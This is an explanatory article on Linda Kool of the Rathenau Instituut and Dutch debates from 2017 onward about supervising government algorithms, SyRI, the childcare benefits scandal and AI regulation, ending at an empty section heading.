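# Linda Kool on algorithm oversight and AI regulation in the Netherlands

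## Who is Linda Kool, and which positions are hers?

Linda Kool is a researcher at the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch public institute that studies the social effects of science and technology and advises parliament on them. She coordinates its research on the digital society. Since 2017 she and her co-authors have argued that the Netherlands needs stronger supervisory bodies, that government should be accountable for the algorithms it uses on citizens, and that Europe needs binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Two affairs made those arguments more influential in Dutch politics. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and in 2020 a court stopped SyRI, a government system that profiled citizens to detect fraud.

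According to her Rathenau Instituut staff page, *Linda Kool MSc MA*, Kool studied social science informatics at the University of Amsterdam, and then European studies of society, science and technology at Maastricht and Oslo. She worked on the social implications of new information technology at TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, and moved to the Rathenau Instituut as a senior researcher in 2012. Besides algorithms, she works on robotics, virtual assistants, smart cities, surveillance technology, satellites and quantum computing. Her work on these topics examines how such technologies change work, schools, border control and government agencies, and what using them responsibly would require.

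The same page gives her current title as coordinator and mentions seats on two outside bodies, a UNESCO expert group on AI and the digital transition committee of the Social and Economic Council (SER), where employers, unions and independent experts advise the Dutch government. She probably still holds all three positions, but the page is undated and is the only source for the two seats.

Kool has published nearly all her work on algorithms through her employer, so readers need to know what kind of organization it is before they can tell what she thinks.

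### The Rathenau Instituut

The institute dates from 1986 and falls administratively under the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, according to *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, a profile from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies. Its formal task is to contribute to public debate and political judgement about science and technology, and its main audience is both chambers of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament. It has a small staff, which *Evaluation Rathenau Institute* (2018), from Dialogic, the consultancy that supplied the secretary for an outside evaluation, put at around 50.

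The Rathenau Instituut is state-funded but chooses its own subjects. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science pays its basic budget through the Academy, according to *Niederlande*, a profile on the German research portal Kooperation international, and the institute earns more through contract research for Dutch ministries, provinces and European institutions. Its board picks the themes for each two-year work programme after consulting a council of people from academia, business, politics and journalism, EPTA reports. On its *About us* page, the institute describes itself as an "independent knowledge institute" that advises on request and on its own initiative.

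Some of Kool's best-known work was commissioned by the Ministry of the Interior, which is responsible for digital government and would have to act on the advice. The ministry requested the 2017 report *Opwaarderen* (together with the Senate), the 2022 report on profiling algorithms and the 2023 study of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Such commissions need not bias the conclusions. In a motion of September 2014, the Senate had asked for a study of whether an ethics commission for digitalisation was desirable, and Kool, Timmer and colleagues answered in *Opwaarderen* that a commission alone would not solve the problem.

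The institute's own caution is a subtler pressure on what it publishes. Its annual report for 2023 (Rathenau Instituut, 2024) quotes an evaluation committee that urged it to be less modest and to take positions more openly in public debate. If the committee was right, the published texts may be milder than what individual researchers would say for themselves, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

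The institute's best-known way of reaching members of parliament is the Message to Parliament (*Bericht aan het Parlement*), a policy brief that staff send shortly before a debate on a subject the institute has studied. The Rathenau Instituut's *Herziening van de Wiv 2017*, a recent example, came out on 20 August 2026, two weeks before a House committee was due to debate the intelligence services, and made a few recommendations for revising the law that governs them. Researchers also speak at round tables and technical briefings, and they visit parliamentary groups that ask for an explanation. A committee can order new research directly, without a ministry's permission or a formal motion, as the Rathenau Instituut (2023) told incoming members of the House committee on digital affairs.

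None of this obliges a minister to act, but a report can draw a formal reply. The clearest example is *Algoritmes afwegen* ("Weighing algorithms"), a 93-page study that Hamer, Lemmens and Kool (2022) published on 17 May 2022. That month, members of parliament also received a brief of the same title with seven recommendations (Rathenau Instituut, 2022). The government replied on 7 October in a letter to parliament, available through Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publication site. The letter grouped the recommendations and set out what the government was doing or planned to do about them.

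The Senate moved more slowly. From 2020, the institute supported the Senate's working group on AI, which led to a written exchange with the government. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023) records that exchange. In the plenary debate that followed, one of the senators who had started the group thanked the institute for its help.

### Algorithm, AI system, supervisory body

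An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to sort, score or decide. It can be very simple. Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar who once worked for the tax authority, gave senators the example of a Dutch speeding fine, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van de besloten bijeenkomst van de werkgroep AI* (2021). Officials used to argue over who had been driving. The legislature then changed the rule so that a computer could apply it, issuing a fine based on a number plate and a speed.

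An AI system is a computer system that performs tasks people associate with intelligence, such as recognising a face or estimating a risk. Catholijn Jonker, a professor of AI at Delft and Leiden, told the Senate that engineers build such systems in two ways (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst*, 2021). They can write down what experts know as rules, or they can let the computer find patterns in a large number of examples. A system that has learned from examples can read handwriting by calculating the chance that a figure is a 0 or a 1. In older versions, people decided what the computer should look at, such as how curved the lines are. In deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks, the system learns this from the examples. The results are often better, but it becomes very hard to say why the system gave a particular answer.

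Jonker illustrated the trade-off with a story from around 1990 about two teams that had to get a computer to fly a small aircraft. One team interviewed pilots and wrote down their knowledge, but after three weeks, with thirty people working on it, its aircraft still did not fly. The other team connected the controls to a computer and recorded a pilot using them, and its aircraft flew within a day. But the first team would have known exactly what was in its system, because its members had put it there themselves.

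Rule-based systems can do harm, not just learning systems. *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming*, a Rathenau Instituut note to the Senate, points out that the childcare benefits scandal showed the risks of rule-based systems too. It adds that such systems can be so large and so poorly documented that officials struggle to explain a decision. This is a good reason to talk about "algorithms" when the subject is government, and to keep "AI" for learning systems.

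A supervisory body (*toezichthouder*) is a public authority that checks whether organisations obey the law and can act when they do not. The most relevant one here is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. If hospital staff read a patient's file out of curiosity, the AP can investigate and fine the hospital. Other authorities supervise financial markets, competition and the media, and an algorithm used by a bank or an online platform can fall under more than one authority.

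### Whose words are they?

Readers might credit three kinds of statements to Kool: words quoted under her name, reports she co-wrote or edited, and institute texts that name no author. These support different conclusions about which positions are hers.

Kool's quoted words are the strongest evidence of her positions, but there are very few of them. The Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, which announced the institute's study of generative AI, includes two sentences from her. She said that politicians and policymakers "need to act now", but that policy takes time to work, and until it does, all citizens and organisations have to ask themselves whether they can use the technology responsibly. The Dutch trade publication Security Management printed the same two sentences in *Risico's van generatieve AI vereisen terughoudendheid in gebruik*. Interviews,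 opinion pieces and hearing testimony under her own name are hard to find.

The quotation shows that Kool publicly held this view as research coordinator when the study came out. The headline's call for restraint and the article's recommendation that regulators should be able to take high-risk generative systems off the market are the institute's conclusions. She may well share them, but she does not state them in her two quoted sentences. People rarely contradict their employer in the employer's own announcement, so the quotation cannot show where she might disagree with the institute.

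Most of Kool's known positions come from reports with her name on the title page. *Opwaarderen*, which appeared in English as *Urgent upgrade* (2017), has four authors: Kool, Jelte Timmer, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est. Co-authors share responsibility for a report's conclusions, so it is fair to say that Kool argued for them, but not to credit her alone with a particular sentence or assume she would have worded it the same way without her three co-authors and a six-member advisory committee. Kool is listed first, a place that often goes to the person who did most of the work, but this convention doesn't prove that she did.

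Even in a signed report, some statements may not be the authors' own. Melanie Peters, then director of the Rathenau Instituut, wrote the foreword to *Opwaarderen* under her own name. It opens with a childhood diary that had a lock, then complains that e-readers now monitor their owners. The summary attributes its main message to the institute, not to the authors.

Rathenau Instituut texts that name no author give the institute's position while Kool coordinated its digital research. Her own view has to be inferred, more safely from some texts than from others. *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek* (2023), a February Message to Parliament, described the choice between rival measures of fairness as political. Kool probably agrees, because the message refers back to *Algoritmes afwegen*, which she co-wrote. The evidence of her view is weaker for *Niet verbieden, maar aanpassen* (2026), roughly "adapt,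 don't ban", a June position paper on a government plan to ban addictive, polarising and anti-democratic algorithms. Saying that Kool opposes the ban would be a guess unless a title page or quotation ties her to the paper.

The options listed in the institute's notes for the Senate are not necessarily the institute's positions, let alone Kool's. *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming* contains a long list of them, including a ban on letting certain AI systems make government decisions without a human, which Johan Wolswinkel, a law professor at Tilburg, proposed. The institute had collected the ideas of the experts it helped to invite, added some reflections of its own, and left the political choice to the senators.

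Kool's presence at a meeting is even weaker evidence of authorship. On 18 May 2021, the chair of the Senate working group welcomed her by name, along with her colleagues Jurriën Hamer and Roos de Jong. This shows that she was on the team supporting the senators two months after the Rathenau Instituut's first note for them, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, but not that she wrote the note.

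The table lists the main documents and Kool's role in each. The role given for the Rathenau Instituut's *Generatieve AI* (2023) is based on the EPTA catalogue, which names the institute as author of the English edition, *Generative AI* (2024).

| Date | Title | Kool's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Opwaarderen* (in English: *Urgent upgrade*) | First of four authors |
| March 2021 | *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* | Institute note; her share unknown |
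| 17 May 2022 | *Algoritmes afwegen*, report | Last of three authors |
| May 2022 | *Algoritmes afwegen*, Message to Parliament | Institute text; she co-wrote the report behind it |
| 26 September 2022 | *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming* | Institute note without a named author |
| February 2023 | *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek*, Message to Parliament | Institute text; her share unknown |
| December 2023 | *Generatieve AI* (English edition March 2024) | Institute text; the announcement quotes her |
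| June 2026 | *Niet verbieden, maar aanpassen* | Institute text; her share unknown |

The list omits Kool's reports from 2018 to 2020. Where her share is unknown, she may have written much of the text or none of it.

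## What did she argue for between 2017 and 2019?

In early 2017 Kool and her co-authors wanted government, companies and civil society to protect public values together, largely under existing laws. By 2019 they were asking for shared, enforceable rules for AI.

The work goes back to September 2014, when the Senate was debating privacy and the intelligence services. About a year earlier, the newspaper NRC had reported on documents from Edward Snowden about Dutch intelligence work. Senator Gerkens of the Socialist Party tabled the motion on an ethics committee for digitalisation, and senators from five other parties signed it. The motion went beyond spying and concerned the Internet of Things, the growing network of internet-connected everyday devices, and its social, legal and psychological effects. Kool and colleagues saw a larger worry behind the motion about whether Dutch laws and institutions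 could cope with these problems. They gave their answer in *Urgent upgrade* in February 2017.

### What *Urgent upgrade* found

Kool and her co-authors first picked eight areas of technology that they expected to shape society over the next ten to fifteen years, including robotics, biometrics, digital platforms and AI. They then searched the scientific literature for the ethical and social problems each one raised. Finally, they used documents and conversations with experts to compare those problems with what Dutch institutions were doing about them up to October 2016. To decide which kinds of institution mattered, they looked at how the Netherlands had dealt with biotechnology, computing, medical research on people and animal experiments over the previous 50 years.

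This is a good way to find subjects that nobody has taken up. It is less useful for judging how well an institution does its job, because a strategic plan doesn't show how many complaints a supervisory body handles or whether companies change their behaviour.

According to Kool and her co-authors, the new technologies work in a loop. A system collects data, analyses them and uses the result to intervene straight away, which produces new data. This can go wrong in predictive policing, when software sends extra officers to a neighbourhood, the officers record more offences because more of them are looking, and the software then predicts even more crime there. Collecting data mainly raises privacy questions, while analysis can lead to discrimination and intervention can threaten people's autonomy.

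Kool and colleagues sorted the problems under seven headings, which later Rathenau texts call the seven public values.

| Public value | Examples of problems |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Surveillance; use of data for a purpose other than the original one |
| Autonomy | Manipulation, paternalism, loss of free choice |
| Safety and security | Identity fraud, poor information security, physical danger |
| Control over technology | Opaque algorithms, unclear responsibility |
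| Human dignity | Dehumanisation, loss of skills, unemployment |
| Equity and equality | Discrimination, exclusion, stigma |
| Balances of power | Unfair competition, exploitation, dependence on dominant companies |

Of the values listed, privacy and equal treatment are legal rights, while control over technology is closer to a condition for protecting the others. The list doesn't rank the values, so it gives no basis for choosing between two that conflict.

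Dutch institutions covered privacy and security far better than other issues. Privacy had its own legislation, campaign groups such as Bits of Freedom, and a supervisory body, the AP, which in January 2016 had gained stronger powers to impose fines. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights dealt with discrimination, but its strategic plan did not mention the effects of technology. No established Dutch campaign group was raising AI or robotics as an issue.

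Government advisory councils had already written about most of the problems in the table, but little of their advice had become policy, and politicians mostly reacted to incidents. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Acties voor een verantwoorde digitale samenleving*, a Message to Parliament about the report, public debate was mainly about privacy and security, and paid much less attention to equal treatment, human dignity and unequal power.

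Kool and her co-authors feared that an ethics committee would make this worse, because everyone else could leave hard questions to it and wait. They also argued that their own study had already done much of the committee's groundwork. The institute arguably had a stake in opposing the committee, which would have done work much like its own. Still, the argument fits the evidence, because if good advice was already failing to become policy, another advisory body was unlikely to help much.

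Instead, they proposed five actions:

1. Ministries should form a joint working group to write a government-wide vision and examine what digitalisation means for fundamental rights.
2. Supervisory bodies should get a stronger role and position.
3. Government, companies and civil society should sign a "Digitisation Agreement" that sets out what each will do to protect public values.
4. The government should start a national debate, so that people understand technologies such as profiling and can refuse the ones they don't want.
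5. Both chambers of parliament should debate the subject regularly, and not only after an incident.

In 2017, Kool and her co-authors still expected a good deal from voluntary commitments. They modelled the Digitisation Agreement on the Dutch Energy Agreement, in which more than forty parties had committed to lower energy consumption. Companies would accept a duty of care and set out the details in codes of conduct. Kool and her co-authors argued that this was in the companies' own interest, since the Senate had blocked two bills on smart energy meters, partly over privacy, and this had delayed the meters considerably.

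### What supervisory bodies lacked

Kool and colleagues wanted every supervisory body, including those for health care, transport and consumer markets, to build expertise. Each should find out which digital problems arise in its own field, which existing rules apply to them, and what knowledge, staff and tools it needs. The bodies should then agree on how to divide the work where their fields overlap.

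*Urgent upgrade* is more cautious about powers. It says that existing mandates will sometimes be enough and sometimes need adjusting, and that new digital problems do not necessarily call for a new authority. In 2016, Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission with strong means of getting information about algorithms. *Urgent upgrade* describes the proposal but does not include it among the five actions.

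Existing arrangements fell short partly because no one was clearly responsible for some problems. It was uncertain who should check software for discrimination, or who would notice that programs from different suppliers gave judges different estimates of the risk of reoffending. It was also often unclear which law applied to a new service. For example, the transport inspectorate had to decide whether UberPop could use drivers without a taxi licence, and banned the service.

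Another problem was that public services increasingly ran on software from private companies, so supervisory bodies often lacked both the information and the powers to check how a system worked and how it affected people. Kool and her co-authors proposed that government, as a buyer, set conditions before signing a contract, such as transparency requirements for complex algorithms, so that developers build them in from the start. This was probably the most practical idea in the report, because a ministry can put a condition in a contract without waiting for a new law. But it doesn't address systems that only private companies use.

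The recommendation on supervision gives no budget or staffing figure and doesn't list the legal powers that any particular body lacked, so a minister could agree with it without committing to much.

### Two proposed human rights

Kool had a smaller part in the institute's other major report of 2017, *Human rights in the robot age* (van Est and Gerritsen, 2017). The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) commissioned and paid for it as background to its own report on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The study's title page includes the credit "with the assistance of Linda Kool", while the EPTA catalogue lists the study under van Est and Kool and leaves out Joost Gerritsen. The title page is the better evidence, so Kool should be counted as a contributor rather than a co-author.

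Van Est and Gerritsen proposed a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful human contact. They argued for the first by pointing to how governments had handled privacy. Each new technology leads to its own small debate, which usually ends in favour of security or the economy, and together these debates steadily reduce privacy. When Dutch consumers worried about shops tracking their phones over Wi-Fi, for example, two members of the government replied that people could turn their phones off.

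Kool and her co-authors' argument for human contact was mainly about care. Some researchers believe that a robot cannot make up for the absence of people in an elderly person's life, and research on solitary confinement shows what prisoners lose in isolation. Kool and her co-authors also borrowed from the debate on autonomous weapons, where experts had called for "meaningful human control".

Both proposals were more modest than the word "right" suggests. In the preface, the institute's director argued for "two, novel, human rights", but in the recommendations the authors asked the Council of Europe to clarify how far the existing rights to privacy and family life include them. Their main recommendation was a new convention on human rights in the robot age, modelled on the Oviedo Convention of 1997, which set common principles for biomedicine.

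*Urgent upgrade* is firmer evidence of Kool's own position because she is its first author. It refers to the study for PACE and describes a new fundamental right to human contact in digital care as necessary, but only raises the question of whether a treaty is needed.

In April 2017, PACE unanimously adopted a recommendation that took up both ideas. It proposed guidelines on recognising a right to refuse profiling, location tracking and manipulation by a digital "coach". It also proposed that elderly and disabled people receiving care be able to choose human contact over a robot, which is narrower than a general right to human contact but easier to apply.

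### The cabinet's reply

The cabinet answered both reports on 9 March 2018 in a letter to the Senate, *Rol van de overheid bij digitale dataverwerking en -uitwisseling II*. In it, interior minister Ollongren (2018) accepted much of the advice and promised a working group of several ministries led by her own, further public dialogue, and more research. She said the cabinet would also ask the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises on long-term questions, how AI affects public values.

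Ollongren agreed that supervision could be stronger, and planned to almost double the AP's budget by adding five million euros in 2018 and another two million from 2019. But all the measures she listed under supervision concerned data protection, the area that *Urgent upgrade* had found to be in the best shape. Some of them, such as the AP's stronger power to impose fines, were older than the report. There was no comparable measure for discrimination or human dignity, and the letter does not mention the Digitisation Agreement.

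The main disagreement was over whether the legal system was badly prepared for big data, robotics and AI. Ollongren argued that human rights law is written in open terms and applies online as well as offline, so lawmakers and courts still had enough room to apply it to new technology. She saw little point in changing the law before researchers had established what was wrong with it. But she conceded that it might need adjustment, and her ministry had already commissioned a legal study of algorithms and human rights.

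The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. *Mensenrechten in het Robottijdperk* (2018), the Rathenau Instituut's Dutch summary of the study for PACE, describes a growing awareness within the Council of Europe that ethical and legal systems are "far from always" prepared. Ollongren first quoted the phrase correctly, but then argued against the stronger claim that legal systems are not well prepared.

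She considered the first proposed right unnecessary. The Dutch constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights already protect people against secret surveillance by the state, she wrote. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, would protect them against companies by requiring companies to inform them and get their consent. This directly answers the request for clarification but only weakly addresses the underlying problem. Van Est and Gerritsen had pointed out that people often can't tell that a system has profiled them, and that data protection law usually doesn't apply when nobody is identifiable.

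Ollongren was more sympathetic to the right to human contact. She called it a public value with features of a human right, agreed that robots should improve human relationships and not replace them, and referred the question to the WRR.

### The 2018 review

In September 2018 the institute published a follow-up, *Directed digitalisation* (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018). It reviewed developments between January 2017 and June 2018 and concluded that the upgrade had begun. The government had published a national digitalisation strategy and set up the working group. More supervisory bodies were paying attention. The consumer and media authorities, for instance, had studied digital news together, and the financial markets authority planned to examine more closely how firms use data. Campaigners had looked beyond data protection, and some had gone to court over SyRI.

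The government had policies on privacy and digital security, but it was mostly still commissioning research on algorithms and the protection of democracy. Facial recognition was already widely used but barely on the policy agenda.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to *Urgent upgrade*. Kool and her co-authors were assessing the response to their own advice, and the GDPR and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to try to influence American voters, came in the same eighteen months. They described government policy as mainly reactive and driven by such incidents.

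Kool and colleagues also changed their recommendations. They no longer recommended the Digitisation Agreement and instead asked companies to put their existing duties of care into practice, still partly through codes of conduct. Their first recommendation was now to make public values the starting point of innovation policy. Fundamental rights and ethics were the last section of the national strategy, and Kool and colleagues feared that both would be an afterthought in practice too.

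They also asked for stronger supervision than they had in 2017. They argued that supervisory bodies needed to be able to enforce the rules, and that policymakers should be ready to change the law where cooperation between these bodies exposed gaps. But they warned that stricter duties for companies could restrict free expression, because online platforms that feared liability for users' posts might remove too much.

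### From ethics codes to legislation

Ethics codes for AI had meanwhile multiplied. Ahead of a government digital summit on 21 March 2019, *This is how we put AI into practice based on European values* (de Jong, Kool and van Est, 2019) discussed codes and principles from Google, Telefónica, the engineers' association IEEE and European advisory groups, among others. The codes largely agreed on which values were at stake, but they often left out unequal power, perhaps because some of them came from the most powerful companies.

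The authors had several objections to relying on such codes. Companies work together in a chain, so it is unclear whose code applies to a product and who decides when two codes conflict. A code also doesn't release a company from obeying existing laws. Above all, nobody can enforce a company's own code, and no democratic process has approved it. The authors worried that the attention to ethics "threatens to stand in the way of follow-up steps".

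De Jong and colleagues considered the codes useful, but only "part of the story". They wanted collective standards and legislation as the basis, with public values built into innovation policy and practical experiments. This was a real change from 2017, when *Urgent upgrade* had recommended codes of conduct as a way for companies to meet their duty of care.

Kool and her co-authors made a stronger case against relying on codes than for new laws. One of their main legal examples was Uber, which the European Court of Justice had classed as a transport service, leaving member states free to set conditions for it. The court had applied existing law to a new kind of company, as Ollongren had said courts could do. Kool and her co-authors replied in effect that many platforms don't fit existing categories, so the law often needs updating. Facebook, for example, could be a social network or a news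 company with the responsibilities that go with it. They wrote two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and did not set out which uses of AI a law should ban or what it should require of developers.

The institute was publishing a lot on the subject, and the article's reading list includes *Decent Digitisation* and *Artificial Intelligence, what's New?*, both from 2018. Later in the spring of 2019, the Rathenau Instituut took the argument to the House of Representatives in *Tekort aan democratische controle over digitalisering*, a Message to Parliament without a named author. It repeats the objections to ethics codes almost word for word, so Kool very likely agreed with that part, though her contribution to the text is unknown.

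The message gives two examples of why supervisory bodies need each other. Four of them had to enforce a single European directive on payment services, and online disinformation touched five areas of law. The institute asked members of parliament to keep checking whether these bodies had enough resources and worked together well enough. It also suggested an agency or fund that could guide people in managing their personal data and compensate them when someone misused it.

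The government was encouraging agencies to open up their data so that as many parties as possible could benefit, but the institute also warned that large technology companies were best placed to use them. Google Maps, for example, used public transport and traffic data free of charge to improve its service and extend its lead. The institute advised deciding case by case whether opening data would benefit society. It also wanted more democratic control over how government agencies analyse and apply data, as well as how they collect them.

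## What must government show before it uses an algorithm on citizens?

Between 2020 and 2023 the Rathenau Instituut worked out what democratic control over government algorithms should involve, partly in a study that Kool co-wrote. An agency that wants to score or select citizens with an algorithm should show that the benefit justifies the intrusion and that no less intrusive method would work. It should also be able to explain the algorithm's results and correct any that are wrong.

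### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a learning algorithm, called the risk classification model, to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A foreign parent could therefore be checked when a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application would not have been. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) concluded that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

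The model helped choose whom to check, but officials decided whether a parent was a fraudster and how much the parent had to repay. They did so under legislation that left no room for individual circumstances, as the Rathenau Instituut pointed out in its March 2021 note for the Senate. Tens of thousands of parents got into serious financial trouble, some of them over small mistakes. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but parents who had made a small mistake would still have faced harsh rules.

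Officials could also discriminate without a learning algorithm. From 2012 to 2020 the tax authority kept a register of people it suspected of fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. *Algoritmes afwegen*, the 2022 Rathenau Instituut study that Kool co-wrote, reports that the accountancy firm PwC found dozens of entries based on a person's nationality or appearance. People on the register could lose access to a personal payment plan. According to the Eerste Kamer's transcript, Marlies van Eck, the legal scholar who had worked for the tax authority, told senators that 240,000 taxpayers had at some point been on the list and that the list had never been lawful.

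Kool and her co-authors blamed both the algorithms and the conditions around them. They argued that legislation, available expertise and working culture affect how an agency builds and uses an algorithm. This is only a short passage of the study, which also examined other cases.

The cabinet also addressed problems beyond the software. The scandal prompted Amnesty International's report *Xenofobe machines* (2021), on the human rights risks of algorithmic decisions. The state secretary answered Amnesty on 4 July in the Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), a letter listing measures on data and discrimination, as well as on the harshness of agencies' decisions and citizens' access to justice.

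A model can still be unfair after nationality is deleted from it. Frank van Harmelen, a professor of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, described to the Eerste Kamer how he had told a student not to let an algorithm select on sex. She removed sex from the data, and the algorithm began selecting on the last letter of people's first names, because many Dutch women's names end in "a". Without the sex column, nobody could measure the discrimination from the data. Postcode, income and family composition can together similarly stand in for ethnicity. A bill published on internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, would prescribe methods for testing government algorithms for such effects.

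### Proportionality, subsidiarity and SyRI

On 3 March 2020, a month after the SyRI judgment, the institute sent members of parliament a message with seven actions for responsible AI. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Zeven acties voor verantwoord innoveren met AI*, the first action was to apply two tests that judges already use in human rights cases:

- **Proportionality:** an application passes if its intrusion on a human right or public value is in balance with its benefit to society.
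- **Subsidiarity:** an application passes if no other one is available that gives the same result without the intrusion.

The institute wanted companies and public bodies to apply both tests at every decision about developing or using AI, and members of parliament to ask ministers for the reasoning. It also asked for clearer legal frameworks, bans on ethically very undesirable uses, stricter export controls, and rules for everyone who handles data along the way. It wanted doctors, teachers and other professionals to be involved in innovation, and Europe to depend less on foreign technology. If a system is too complex for anyone to explain its decisions, the institute wrote, organisations should use a different one.

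SyRI shows how the tests work. From 2014, government bodies could ask for an analysis that combined data from municipalities, the tax authority and other agencies to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The data included fines, education, property, debts and whether someone had completed a civic integration course. SyRI then produced risk reports for the bodies that had asked.

The proportionality test weighs the public interest in stopping fraud against the intrusion on privacy, which was large because SyRI combined sensitive records on people who had given no particular reason for suspicion. The public interest is real, but the Rathenau Instituut noted in 2021 that there was little sign that SyRI had improved detection. The District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020 that the public interest and the intrusion were not in balance and that SyRI violated the right to private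 life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court gave heavy weight to the government's secrecy about the risk model, which meant that neither the judges nor the people it profiled could check how it worked. Van Harmelen later told the senators that SyRI was a relatively traceable kind of learning system, because its makers had chosen which data it used. He may well be right about the technology, but that doesn't help citizens who can't see the model.

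The institute's message does not apply the subsidiarity test to SyRI. Doing so would mean checking whether agencies could have found as much fraud with less data, or by following up specific suspicions. If SyRI added little to detection, they probably could have, and the system would fail this test too. Read literally, the definition of subsidiarity only counts alternatives that involve no intrusion, which is a weakness because almost any fraud check intrudes a little. The institute improved the definition in its note for the Senate a year later by asking for alternatives with "less or no" intrusion.

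### What parliament can demand

The Senate's working group on AI, set up in autumn 2020, wanted to know what a chamber that reviews legislation can do about algorithms. This is difficult partly because many systems never come before the Senate. It voted on the law behind SyRI, but the police introduced the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where officers are needed, under an existing law on police data, so the Senate never debated it as a separate proposal.

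Even after a vote, important choices remain. A law may allow officials to withdraw a permit over serious defects, for example, but a programmer must decide which defects count as serious. In its March 2021 note, the Rathenau Instituut warned that this turns IT staff into policymakers without democratic control over their choices. It proposed four subjects for the senators to discuss with experts: a firmer legal basis for algorithms, the proportionality test, human intervention and supervision, and parliament's role after a law has passed.

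Kool attended the closed meeting of 18 May 2021 that opened these discussions, but the Eerste Kamer's transcript contains no remarks by her. It ends when the last two guest experts leave, just before the senators were to discuss next steps with the Rathenau team.

The Rathenau Instituut's closing note of September 2022 collected the experts' suggestions. Before approving a system, the Senate could require the agency to assess its effects on all human rights and report the results to parliament. The assessment that privacy law already requires mainly covers personal data. Heleen Janssen of the University of Amsterdam and Martiene Branderhorst, director of the Council for Public Administration, wanted a broader duty to include software that government buys. Senators can also check whether a bill leaves officials enough room to depart from the computer's advice.

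Once a system is running, citizens need an explanation of their own case. French agencies have to tell people how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used, where the data came from, and how much weight each factor had. The institute presented this as a possible model for a Dutch law. Such a duty only works if agencies keep good records. Van Eck gave the example of Dutch municipalities, which use computer models to value homes for tax. She said that when owners went to court, a municipality admitted it didn't know what had gone into the computer, and the Supreme Court accepted that it could not hand over that information.

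Arjen Widlak, of the Kafkabrigade foundation, and Branderhorst suggested an annual "data budget", an overview of all the data that government collects and shares, and how this has changed. It would show parliament the combined effect of many systems, which may be serious even if each one passes its own test.

Parliament can also ask for an evaluation once a law has been in force for a year, or make the law temporary, so it lapses unless the system meets criteria agreed beforehand. This is arguably the strongest option, because hardly anyone knows at the time of the vote whether a system will work. SyRI had operated for years without good evidence that it worked. A learning system can also change during use, which is why Albert Meijer, a professor of public management at Utrecht, told the Eerste Kamer that a single check beforehand is not enough. He wanted parliament to examine both the software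 and how people use it. His research group had found that police in Amsterdam had more freedom to ignore a crime prediction than police in Berlin, who used a similar system.

In its own comments on these options, the institute rejected the argument that technology moves too fast for legislation. It wrote that problems such as unexplainable systems have existed for years, and that companies adapt to clear rules, as they did to European privacy law.

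### Three agencies that profile

*Algoritmes afwegen* moved from what parliament can ask to what agencies actually do. In it, the Rathenau Instituut examined how agencies protect human rights when they profile people, which means using a learning system to predict someone's behaviour from their data. Between July 2021 and March 2022, Kool and her co-authors studied three agencies:

| Agency | Task | What it wanted to predict |
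|---|---|---|
| CJIB | Collects fines | How best to collect unpaid fines and prevent mounting debts |
| SVB | Pays state pensions and child benefit | Who might wrongly be receiving a single person's pension |
| UWV | Pays unemployment and disability benefits | Who might be breaking specific rules; who needs help finding work |

The researchers interviewed 13 people, read internal documents and discussed their provisional findings with outside experts at two meetings. They chose agencies that already took measures and were willing to take part, so other agencies may well do worse. The SVB's board and the CJIB's data protection officer declined to be interviewed. The researchers did not examine the systems themselves, so they could report which safeguards the agencies described, but not whether any of the three systems discriminated.

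The three agencies had appointed ethics advisers or set up ethics committees, and testing for bias had become standard during development. But each agency organised its own tests with its own outside partners, and they differed on whether profiling required changes to their complaints procedures. Staff talked about ethical principles and privacy law but rarely about human rights treaties. All three agencies considered their own profiling proportionate.

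Most of the pilots were for enforcement. The agencies wanted to do more to help people, but said this could be hard to fund. They also felt they had little choice about profiling, because politicians expected them to both catch fraud and provide a smooth service. Every agency found the balance acceptable, but this is less convincing because an organisation that thinks it has to use a system is not well placed to decide against it.

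The seven recommendations partly address this. The most important is probably the last, which includes putting the "zero option" of not profiling at all on the table whenever an agency tests proportionality. Kool and her co-authors also wanted agencies to evaluate in a comparable way whether their systems work, and to explore profiling that supports citizens. The other six recommendations were:

1. Make legal and ethical requirements workable, by recording who in the agency is responsible for what.
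2. Build ethical expertise throughout the organisation, and ask panels of citizens about the effects of a system.
3. Keep investing in privacy checks.
4. Be more open about bias testing and share expertise on a national platform.
5. Inform the public actively, including through a register of algorithms.
6. Strengthen complaints procedures and clarify what agencies must be able to explain.

In the accompanying Message to Parliament, the Rathenau Instituut added that agencies should avoid profiling that is legal but has socially undesirable effects. This is difficult to enforce, since no court can stop an agency from doing something merely because it is undesirable.

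### Choices that safeguards don't remove

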